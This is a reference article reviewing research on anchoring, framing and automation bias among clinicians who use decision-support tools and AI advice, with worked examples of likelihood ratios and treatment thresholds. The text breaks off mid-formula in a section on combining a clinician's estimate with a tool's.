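# Framing and Anchoring Effects in Clinicians Using Decision-Support Tools

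## What anchoring, framing and a diagnostic standard are

Clinical decision-support tools are software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. They range from a rule that triggers an alert when two drugs interact harmfully to a large language model that discusses a case in ordinary prose. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a number or idea encountered early can keep later judgements close to it (anchoring), and that people can make different decisions when the same facts are worded differently (framing). Both effects occur in doctors. A tool adds another early diagnosis and another wording to the consultation. Its influence is hard to judge because it may be right where the doctor is wrong.

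In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man of 68 with long-standing heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor examines him and diagnoses worsening heart failure. She puts the chance of pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, at about one in ten. A tool in the hospital's record system then lists possible diagnoses, with pulmonary embolism at the top. The doctor changes her mind and starts an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but raises the risk of bleeding. Whether she was right to change her mind depends on what the list added to what she already knew about this man, and on how sure a doctor should be before giving the drug. A scan the next morning can't settle the question, because careful and careless decisions can both turn out well or badly.

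### Anchoring and framing

An anchoring effect occurs when a judgement stays closer to an earlier value or diagnosis than the evidence justifies. The error is adjusting too little from the earlier value, not starting from it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the standard experiment in 1974. In its best-known version, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

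*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) sets out a common explanation of anchoring. To compare a quantity with the anchor, people search their memory for facts that would fit it, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. On this account, a doctor who has just asked herself whether a patient has an embolism would think of the fast pulse, which fits that diagnosis, more readily than the swollen ankles.

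A framing effect occurs when people make different decisions depending on how the same information is worded or presented. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used the term "decision frame" for the decision-maker's conception of the options, their outcomes and the probabilities that link them. In their account, the frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the decision-maker's norms, habits and personal characteristics. Their standard example is a disease that will kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When a second group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the first programme, in which 400 people would die for certain. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians.

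Such reversals violate invariance, the rule that different descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) add the condition that the decision-maker must agree, on reflection, that the descriptions are of the same problem. Hardly anyone would dispute that saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. Equivalence is less clear in clinical language, and some of the evidence below depends on whether two versions of a case history really are the same history.

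### Errors that resemble anchoring

Writers on diagnosis often confuse anchoring with related concepts. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) discusses a real case that helps distinguish them. A 61-year-old man with a previous stroke saw his primary care doctor about burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor diagnosed peripheral neuropathy (nerve damage) and referred him to podiatry. Over two months the man returned six times, to the same doctor or to urgent care, and each time received the same diagnosis and referral. When he reached an emergency department, his leg was dusky and no pulse could be felt in it. Atherosclerosis had closed the main artery of the thigh, and his leg was amputated above the knee.

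Premature closure is the failure to consider alternatives once a first impression has formed. Arterial disease was never considered in this case, although it affected 15% of primary care patients with foot pain in the cohorts that Etchells cites. Anchoring came later, when the diagnosis stayed the same even though the pain grew worse and remained on one side, while neuropathy usually affects both. Confirmation bias affects the search for information. A doctor with this bias asks about more tingling in the bad foot but not whether the other foot hurts, even though the answer could count against neuropathy. In one experiment that Etchells reports, only 17% of medical students looked for information that could distinguish between the main possible diagnoses.

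Automation bias means accepting a tool's output in place of one's own check, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the tool missed. No tool played a part in this man's care, so automation bias cannot explain what happened to him. Automation bias and anchoring overlap when a tool's wrong diagnosis comes first and the doctor stays near it. If an alert system gives no warning and the doctor therefore skips a check she would otherwise have made, the error is automation bias but not anchoring, because she had no earlier value to stay close to.

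### What happens in doctors who use no tool

In one of the early large experiments, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five; with radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gives the corresponding numbers of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report that the share choosing radiation rose from 18% of 247 respondents in the survival version to 44% of 336 in the mortality version, and that the effect was no smaller in experienced physicians than in patients.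 They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

Respondents also chose surgery more often when McNeil and colleagues named the two treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. Both changes altered more than the wording, because a name brings in whatever the reader knows about surgery and life expectancy summarizes the data differently. The contrast between living and dying isolates the effect of framing. It shows what doctors would want for themselves as imaginary patients, which may differ from what they would recommend.

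The best test of numerical anchoring in doctors is by Brewer and colleagues, who posted a vignette, a written patient case, to 461 family physicians in Iowa and received 191 replies. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, pain on breathing, slight fever, breathlessness and a heart rate of 104. Some findings in the case suggested pulmonary embolism and others made it less likely. Some doctors first stated whether the chance of embolism was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. All then gave their own estimate, which averaged 23% after the low number and 53% after the high one. Telling some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asking them to justify those answers in writing, did not reduce the gap.

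Yet the doctors in both groups planned much the same care. Brewer and colleagues scored each plan as waiting, testing, or treating and admitting to hospital, and the score was unrelated to the anchor. The scale is coarse, with 112 of 174 doctors on the middle step, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The doctors might also have taken the anchor as a hint, because a 90% printed in a medical questionnaire can seem more relevant than the spin of a wheel.

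The way a colleague describes a case can also affect the diagnosis. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), Popovich and colleagues gave emergency and internal medicine doctors written cases in two versions, with the same objective facts but a different slant. According to McCoin's *Framing Bias* (2019), 69 doctors took part. Everyone who read the version slanted toward pulmonary embolism listed it as a possible diagnosis, and 95% would have ordered a blood test or scan for it. Among readers of the other version, 50% listed it and 30% would have tested for it. Seniority did not protect doctors from the effect. The odds ratio was 79, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to about 1,400, so the direction of the effect is well supported but its size is very uncertain.

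Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, reused these cases with 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia. To create the slant, one version opened with familiar cues such as "hemoptysis", "tachycardia" and the recent surgery. The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer terms: blood-tinged sputum, a heart rate of 110, a past gallbladder operation. The slant again changed how many doctors named embolism (p = 0.01) and, among the 32 who named it, how many put it first (odds ratio 13.6, interval 2.2 to 85.9). The second case, on interstitial lung disease, gave no usable result because only 9% of the doctors named that disease under either version.

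This probably does mostly break invariance, since any doctor knows that hemoptysis is blood in the sputum. But a colleague who opens a handover with that word has usually judged it important, so the listener has some reason to give weight to the emphasis. Nobody had made such a judgement in the experiments, which is one reason to be careful in applying their numbers to a ward.

For a long time, it was unclear how much these effects influenced the care of real patients. *The Effects of Information Framing on the Practices of Physicians* (McGettigan, Sly and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the literature on how the presentation of trial results sways doctors. According to the review's library record, the effects on actual practice were unknown. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) later examined records of real visits, though for a different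 kind of information. It covered 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor sees such a patient, a triage nurse enters a reason for the visit. The entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for clinical risk factors. Their results, mention against no mention, were these:

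| Outcome | Heart failure in the visit reason | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Any test for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes to that test, among patients tested | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| Blood test for heart failure (BNP) | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The argument depends on the last row, which shows that embolism turned out to be about as common in both groups. If it had been less common in patients whose nurse mentioned heart failure, testing fewer of them would have been sensible. Instead, the doctors seem to have been slower to look for a condition that was just as common. However, the confidence interval for the difference in embolism runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer to 0.36 more. Against a base of 1.1%, a true rate a fifth lower or a third higher would fit the data. Nurses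 also do not mention heart failure at random. These patients had more admissions for it and fewer signs of embolism, and a patient who blames his heart when talking to the nurse probably does so again with the doctor. Ly and colleagues acknowledge these problems and claim only that the pattern is consistent with anchoring. Their study is still the closest parallel in this group to a tool's early suggestion, because the nurse's few words are in the record before the doctor meets the patient.

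### Where a tool can anchor or frame

The tools in use in 2026 reach the clinician in several forms, and the opportunities for influence differ with the form.

| Kind of tool | What the clinician receives | Where it can anchor | Where it can frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or risk band computed from a few findings, as in the Wells score for pulmonary embolism | The number becomes the starting point for the clinician's own estimate | A percentage or a label such as "low risk"; risk of disease or chance of its absence |
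| Alert | A message that appears when the record meets a rule or a model's output passes a cut-off | One condition comes up before the clinician has thought of others | Colour, urgency, a diagnosis or merely the abnormal values |
| Marked image | A box, outline or heat map on a scan | Attention goes to the marked place and may stay there | Strength of the marking, a confidence figure beside it |
| Ranked list | Several diagnoses in order | The top entry | The order, the length of the list, a flag on dangerous conditions |
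| Conversation | Free-text answers from a large language model | The first answer, on which later questions build | Tone, emphasis, the choice of findings in a summary |

These tools also differ in when the clinician sees their output. A score usually requires her to collect the findings first, which gives her a chance to form her own view. An alert can arrive before she has opened the notes. In a conversation, she normally writes first, and her message may already contain her anchor.

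Etchells later tried something similar with the case of the man who lost his leg. He typed four findings into a commercial diagnosis program: pain in the left foot, numbness in the left foot, foot drop, and loss of sensation in the left leg. The program returned compartment syndrome, tarsal tunnel syndrome, thromboangiitis obliterans, POEMS syndrome and diabetic neuropathy, but not the man's actual disease. Etchells argues that the third entry, a disease of the blood vessels, might have prompted the doctors to think of arteries. That is possible, but the fifth entry is a neuropathy, and a doctor already set on neuropathy could have taken the list as confirmation.

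### Probability and the treatment threshold

Telling a good change of mind from a bad one takes a little arithmetic. The pre-test probability is the probability of disease before the next piece of information arrives. For arterial disease in Etchells's setting it would be 15%, and for embolism in the invented case it is the doctor's 10%. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable that finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is worthless for this purpose. To combine the two, one turns the probability into odds and multiplies:

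odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A doctor can treat a tool's output like any other finding. Suppose the tool in the invented case puts embolism first in 60% of patients who have it and in 15% of comparable patients who do not. Its likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4. The doctor's 10% estimate equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the tool instead puts embolism first in 40% of the patients without it, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 14%.

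The doctor needs the ratio that holds among "comparable" patients, meaning patients who look the same to her. If the tool ranks embolism first because of a fast pulse she has already taken into account, its list adds little, and she would count the pulse twice if she changed her estimate as much as the raw figure suggests. The list adds a good deal when the tool uses information she doesn't have, such as an operation three weeks ago mentioned in a letter she has not read.

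A probability does not yet tell anyone what to do. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who does not, both in the same units. At probability p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

p* = H/(H + B)

Treatment does more good than harm on average only when the probability of disease is above p*. If an anticoagulant does three times as much good to a patient with an embolism as it does harm to one without, p* is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The three-to-one ratio is invented, and real ratios are hard to agree on. The formula also leaves out further testing, which often comes before treatment. A test is worth ordering when its result could move the probability across p*, so testing has its own, lower threshold.

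Thresholds are one possible reason why the anchor in Brewer and colleagues more than doubled doctors' estimates, from 23% to 53%, without changing their plans. Both estimates may lie in the range where a doctor would order a scan.

### The diagnostic standard and how to lose it

A diagnostic standard is the rule that sets how much weight a clinician or tool gives each finding and how probable a disease must be before they diagnose or treat it. Signal detection theory similarly distinguishes between how well a clinician separates the sick from the healthy (d′) and how readily the clinician calls a case diseased (c). Clinicians seldom state their standard and may not be able to, so an observer has to infer it from what they do across many patients.

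A change of judgement is warranted if it is explained by new information about the patient or by a real change in what is at stake for the patient. The move from 10% to 31% is warranted if the tool's ratio really is 4 for a doctor who knows what this one knows. Starting the drug is then warranted too, because 31% is above the threshold of 25%. If the ratio is 1.5, she should still raise her estimate a little, but not treat. A change in the stakes can change the decision even when the probability stays the same. If the man had bled recently, so that needless treatment would do him three times the harm, H would equal B and the threshold would rise to 50%. A doctor who withheld the drug at 31% would then be applying the same standard as before.

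A clinician or tool has a lost standard when irrelevant features change their advice, or when relevant changes in the patient do not. The term is this reference's own and does not come from the clinical literature. In Brewer and colleagues' experiment, a number with no bearing on the patient changed the probability estimates, which fits the first half of the definition, although the treatment plans held steady. Etchells's case fits the second half, because the diagnosis stayed the same over six return visits while the patient's leg got worse.

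Losing a standard is not the same as being wrong. A doctor who treats for embolism only at 90% certainty may apply that rule consistently and harm many patients, while another may follow the typography of an alert and happen to be right. The size of a change in judgment doesn't show whether a doctor has lost her standard either. Researchers express that size as the weight of advice, the share of the distance toward the advice that a person moves. In the invented case, the doctor was responding to the layout of the list if she would have left the man's treatment alone had embolism been third with the same stated probability.

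## The case that decision-support tools pull clinicians into error

Critics of decision-support tools worry most that wrong advice will lead clinicians into errors they would not have made alone. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, accept that most research finds better overall performance with a tool, but add that people often overlook the new errors it introduces. An average gain doesn't help a patient whose doctor dropped the right diagnosis because of the tool's advice. If wrong advice misleads specialists too, a hospital can't rely on its senior staff to catch the tool's mistakes.

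To show that a tool caused an error, a researcher needs to know how the clinician would have done without it. A wrong answer after wrong advice is not enough evidence, because clinicians and tools can both get hard cases wrong. The studies differ a good deal in how well they establish clinicians' unaided performance.

### Correct answers given up

Friedman and colleagues (1999) compared the diagnoses that clinicians gave before and after consulting a computer program. In 12% of cases, the clinician gave the correct diagnosis only after the consultation. In 6%, the clinician gave it before the consultation but not after, which is called a negative consultation. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, compares this result with three others of similar design. Berner (2003) found negative consultations in 21 of 272 cases (8%). Westbrook (2005) found a rate of 7%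 and McKibbon (2006) 11%, although McKibbon's physicians chose their own electronic information resources, which differ considerably from software that advises on a particular patient.

These percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the clinician was wrong from the start, so the share of correct answers lost is higher. In Westbrook's data, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. Out of every 100 answers, 29 were right at first and 7 of those became wrong, while 28 wrong answers became right. The system helped four times as often as it harmed, but it still led clinicians to abandon about a quarter of their initially correct answers.

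Some of that loss may have nothing to do with the system, because people who answer the same question twice sometimes abandon a right answer unprompted. These studies had no control group to show how often this happens, so Goddard excluded them from her meta-analysis. The figures also don't separate clinicians who followed wrong advice from those who misread good advice.

Her meta-analysis pooled four experiments that compared clinicians with and without a tool in cases where the tool was wrong. Having the tool raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Clinicians with the tool decided wrongly on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), and those without it on 172 of 407 (42%). That is about 12 extra wrong decisions for every 100 cases in which the tool errs.

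Three of the four experiments used computer readings of electrocardiograms. In the fourth, by Sowan (2006), nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for drug infusions. An order is not quite advice, but leaving out that experiment hardly changes the crude ratio.

Doctors who saw no computer reading still got 42% of these cases wrong, probably because the tracings the computer misreads are often difficult for people too. Blaming the tool for every wrong answer that followed wrong advice would attribute 54 errors per 100 to it, when it added about 12.

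Some of the added errors affected treatment decisions. In Southern's 2009 experiment, which Goddard included, 17 of 56 residents given a wrong computer reading recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 residents without the reading.

Researchers had long associated automation bias with people who monitor several things at once, such as pilots. In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, when the tool's answer took a lot of work to check. They found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. Several later experiments have the same weakness, including some with very large effects.

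### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them than radiologists. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a piece of diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. The participants rated the advice and then gave a final diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

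Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated advice with that label as poorer, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much. Hospitals may therefore learn little about how doctors use a tool by asking whether they trust it.

In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and other physicians performed 38% better. The researchers called physicians "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the wrong advice they received.

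But "every time" here refers to only two cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each case, luck alone would make 25% err on both cases and 25% on neither, which is close to the observed split. So the experiment is weak evidence that some doctors are especially susceptible to wrong advice. Its averages are more useful. When given wrong advice, radiologists made the wrong diagnosis about half the time and the other physicians about 62% of the time.

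It is harder to say how many of those errors the advice caused, because nobody read the X-rays without advice. The 40% gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The harm may be concentrated in known blind spots, since the gap was large for two X-rays involving such areas, behind the heart and at the top of the lung. A doctor who doesn't think to look there has little reason to doubt a confident wrong suggestion.

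Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much steeper fall in mammography, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI, but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

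| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced readers, but still got most ratings wrong. This is the most direct evidence here that expertise reduces the effect without removing it. However, the comparison is again between correct and wrong suggestions, rather than with unaided reading. Radiologists can disagree about neighbouring categories on a graded scale, so unaided readers might also have rated some of the 12 mammograms incorrectly.

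In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. So they overlooked many cancers they could find unaided when the tool marked nothing. This is automation bias without an obvious anchor. The study is small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

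### Doses, alerts and written cases

Many decisions in intensive care have no agreed right answer against which to score doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked through 16 cases from a pool of 24. In some cases, the doctor saw only the patient's details. In others, the doctor also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, or the dose suggested by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. In the rest, the doctor saw the AI's dose with a simple explanation.

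Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without extra information (p = 0.002). Their vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute (p = 0.010). Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, fluid rates differed by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.872). If a 70 ml difference can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between doctors, part of the 90 ml difference is probably ordinary variation too.

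The contrast between the AI and the other doctors is also less clear because the two sources recommended different doses, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly for the case against tools, nobody could say which doses were right. The experiment is evidence that suggestions influenced doctors, but whether they caused harm depends on whether the suggested dose was worse than what the doctor would have chosen. The experiment does make the worry more concrete, because a single number, given without any range, changed how doctors with a median of 11 years' experience treated very sick patients.

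Electronic prescribing has clearer right answers. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 participants on simulated prescriptions with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no support. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors. When the tool failed to flag a problem, errors of omission rose by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the task. Participants made errors of commission, acting on false alerts, at rates of 51.7% to 65.8%. Because the study included prescribing without support, its results come closer than those of Gaube or Dratsch to showing errors that people would not have made alone.

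Large language models might mislead clinicians more easily than alerts do, since they present conclusions in fluent, confident prose. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, at least shows that physicians can make errors by following such a model's advice, even when they are free to ignore it. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted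 errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know the participants' group assignments scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

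Those averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. The drop would be larger among physicians who read them. However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on help. All the physicians were trained, so Sánchez rightly concludes that the training failed to prevent the effect but may still have reduced it.

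### How far expertise protects

Expertise appears to help most when a clinician has to recognize that advice is wrong. This may explain why the research looks inconsistent. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the ten that examined whether experts agree with an AI less often than non-experts, five found that they do and five found no clear relationship. But overall agreement is a poor measure of whether expertise protects against bad advice, because an expert who accepts good advice more often and bad advice less often than a junior colleague could agree with the tool equally often. Two studies in the review looked specifically at wrong advice, and in both the experts were less likely to follow it.

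Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' years of experience had no association with how closely they kept to the suggested fluid dose, and only a very weak one for the vasopressor dose (r = −0.086). These results are hard to use here for the same reason, since without a right dose we cannot tell whether the senior doctors were better at choosing when to comply.

Years in practice may also be a poor guide to who follows wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but no participant characteristic they measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In Goddard's review, one study of medication systems found more tool-related errors among older users. Another, by Dreiseitl (2005), found that physicians accepted a tool's advice more readily when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. That confidence depends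 on the case as well as on experience, so a senior cardiologist may have little of it when diagnosing a rash. Nagendran and colleagues cite a dermatology study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong.

Goddard found that inexperienced users were more likely to follow a decision-support tool's mistakes but also gained the most from it. Withholding tools from junior doctors would prevent some of the errors described here but would also lose much of the benefit.

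### How wrong advice takes hold

One proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which clinicians start from the tool's answer and adjust too little. For example, a doctor who would have chosen 100 ml of fluid an hour sees a suggestion of 300, thinks it too high and settles on 200. There is no halfway point between pneumonia and a collapsed lung, so anchoring on a suggested diagnosis would mean overestimating its probability even after finding evidence against it. None of the experiments on wrong advice recorded how clinicians' estimates of this probability changed as they worked.

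The advice may also change what the clinician looks for. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians who are given a diagnosis in advance look for features that agree with it. They point out that doctors normally look at a case before asking a colleague, whereas a tool can give its answer first. Brewer and colleagues explain anchoring in a similar way, except that in their account the supporting facts come from memory rather than an image. The eye-tracking study offers some support, since the readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect. But a change in gaze doesn't show what a reader was hoping to find, and for the missed cancers, readers had no suggestion to confirm.

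Clinicians may also accept advice to save the effort of checking it. Goddard reports that heavy workloads and time pressure can increase reliance on a tool, and Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. This would explain why the bias appears when an answer is hard to check. But the evidence is mixed. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected the bias. Goddard also describes a study in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely.

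Timing could help tell these explanations apart, because a clinician who skips the check should finish sooner. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors took about 83 seconds per case without advice and 79 with the AI's dose, a difference that chance could easily explain. They evidently did not just copy the number. Insufficient adjustment and a one-sided search both fit that result better than saved effort does, at least for this task. Prescribing a dose on a screen leaves little to look up, and clinicians may be more tempted to skip a check when it means opening three other records.

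Trust complicates all of these accounts. Goddard describes reliance as a trade-off between confidence in oneself and trust in the tool, and she thinks badly calibrated trust may be the strongest cause of over-reliance. But a clinician may follow a tool's advice because she has good reason to think it is usually right. When the tool is wrong, she will give the same answer as a colleague who followed it without thinking about the case, and accuracy scores alone can't distinguish the two.

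### Planted errors and taught trust

The obvious objection to these experiments is that so much of the advice was deliberately wrong. Each of Gaube and colleagues' participants received wrong advice in a quarter of cases. The advice was also wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and for half of the vignettes given to the affected group in the ChatGPT trial. Sánchez judges the error rate in the mammography experiment to be far above that of systems in clinical use. That experiment also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, so readers who relaxed after those ten were learning from experience. The researchers then introduced wrong suggestions without telling them.

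The frequency of errors clearly matters for the total harm. If a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and its errors raise the clinician's chance of a wrong decision by d, then:

extra wrong decisions per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × e × d

Goddard's pooled estimate for d, the increase in wrong decisions when the tool is wrong, is about 12 percentage points. At that rate, a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases would add 36 wrong decisions per 1,000, and one that is wrong in 2% would add 2.4. Neither figure counts the decisions the tool improves when it is right. Planting errors is a sensible way to estimate d, because a researcher who waited for rare natural mistakes would need thousands of cases, but experiments that do this cannot estimate e, the error rate, for any real tool.

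The formula treats d as fixed, which is doubtful. Goddard reports studies, many of them from aviation, in which people monitored a system less carefully when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, while less reliable systems sometimes kept users more alert. If clinicians behave similarly, they are more likely to miss a given error from a good tool than one from an experimental tool that is often wrong. But experiments may also overstate how often clinicians miss errors, because participants may review cases less carefully online, where no patient depends on the answer, as Gaube and colleagues concede. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in clinical work.

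The run of ten correct suggestions partly resembles clinical practice, where users also come to trust a tool after a series of right answers, usually a much longer one. A sudden jump to 30% errors would be unusual, although a tool can perform worse in practice than its users suppose. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. These figures don't measure how often clinicians went along with the model when it was wrong.

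Direct evidence from practice is scarce. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only 2 took place in real clinical settings. Some evidence about real machine errors comes from an older technology, computerized reading of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots. It is not known how many of those tracings the same clinicians would have misread unaided.

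## The case that moving toward a tool's advice is usually warranted

Clinicians also err when they reject good advice. An analysis limited to cases where the tool was wrong, such as Goddard's, necessarily leaves out these errors. Defenders of decision-support tools argue that such errors are common and that critics mistake a sensible response to evidence for a weakness.

Those who defend moving toward a tool's advice argue that advice from an accurate source is evidence about the patient, like a blood test. A doctor who left her estimate unchanged after a good test came back positive would need to justify doing so. In theory, someone who weighs evidence correctly cannot expect to do worse by receiving more of it, because she can ignore worthless evidence.

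Goddard's estimate of about 12 extra wrong decisions per 100 tool errors also looks less alarming when weighed against the errors that good advice prevents. Over 100 cases, a tool that errs in 5% of them would cause about 0.6 extra wrong decisions, so it does more good than harm if its advice prevents more than 0.6 errors in the 95 cases it gets right. At the 30% error rate of Dratsch's mammography experiment, it would have to prevent more than 3.6 errors in the other 70 cases.

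Other experiments can detect only benefit. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to their earlier X-ray study. Marking the relevant area on the image raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that, after a correct AI alert, emergency physicians ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle collapsed lungs they had first missed. A fair test has to record both the errors corrected and the correct answers lost in the same set of cases.

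### Why two estimates are better than one

Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging two estimates lets some of the random errors cancel out.

Suppose a patient's heart pumps out 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. A doctor looking at the ultrasound estimates 50%, and a tool gives 34%. Their errors are 10 and 6 points, or 8 on average, but the midpoint of their estimates is 42%, only 2 points off. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the term "bracketing" for estimates like these, which fall on either side of the truth. If the tool had given 46%, its error would still be 6 points, but the midpoint would be 48%, which is 8 points off. If two judges' estimates bracket the truth at least once, averaging must beat the average judge, though it may not beat the better one, as the 46% example shows. Experiments in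 that paper found that many people wrongly expect an average to be no more accurate than the average judge.

An equal split is best only when the two sources are equally good. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best share to give the tool is:

w = σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_t²)

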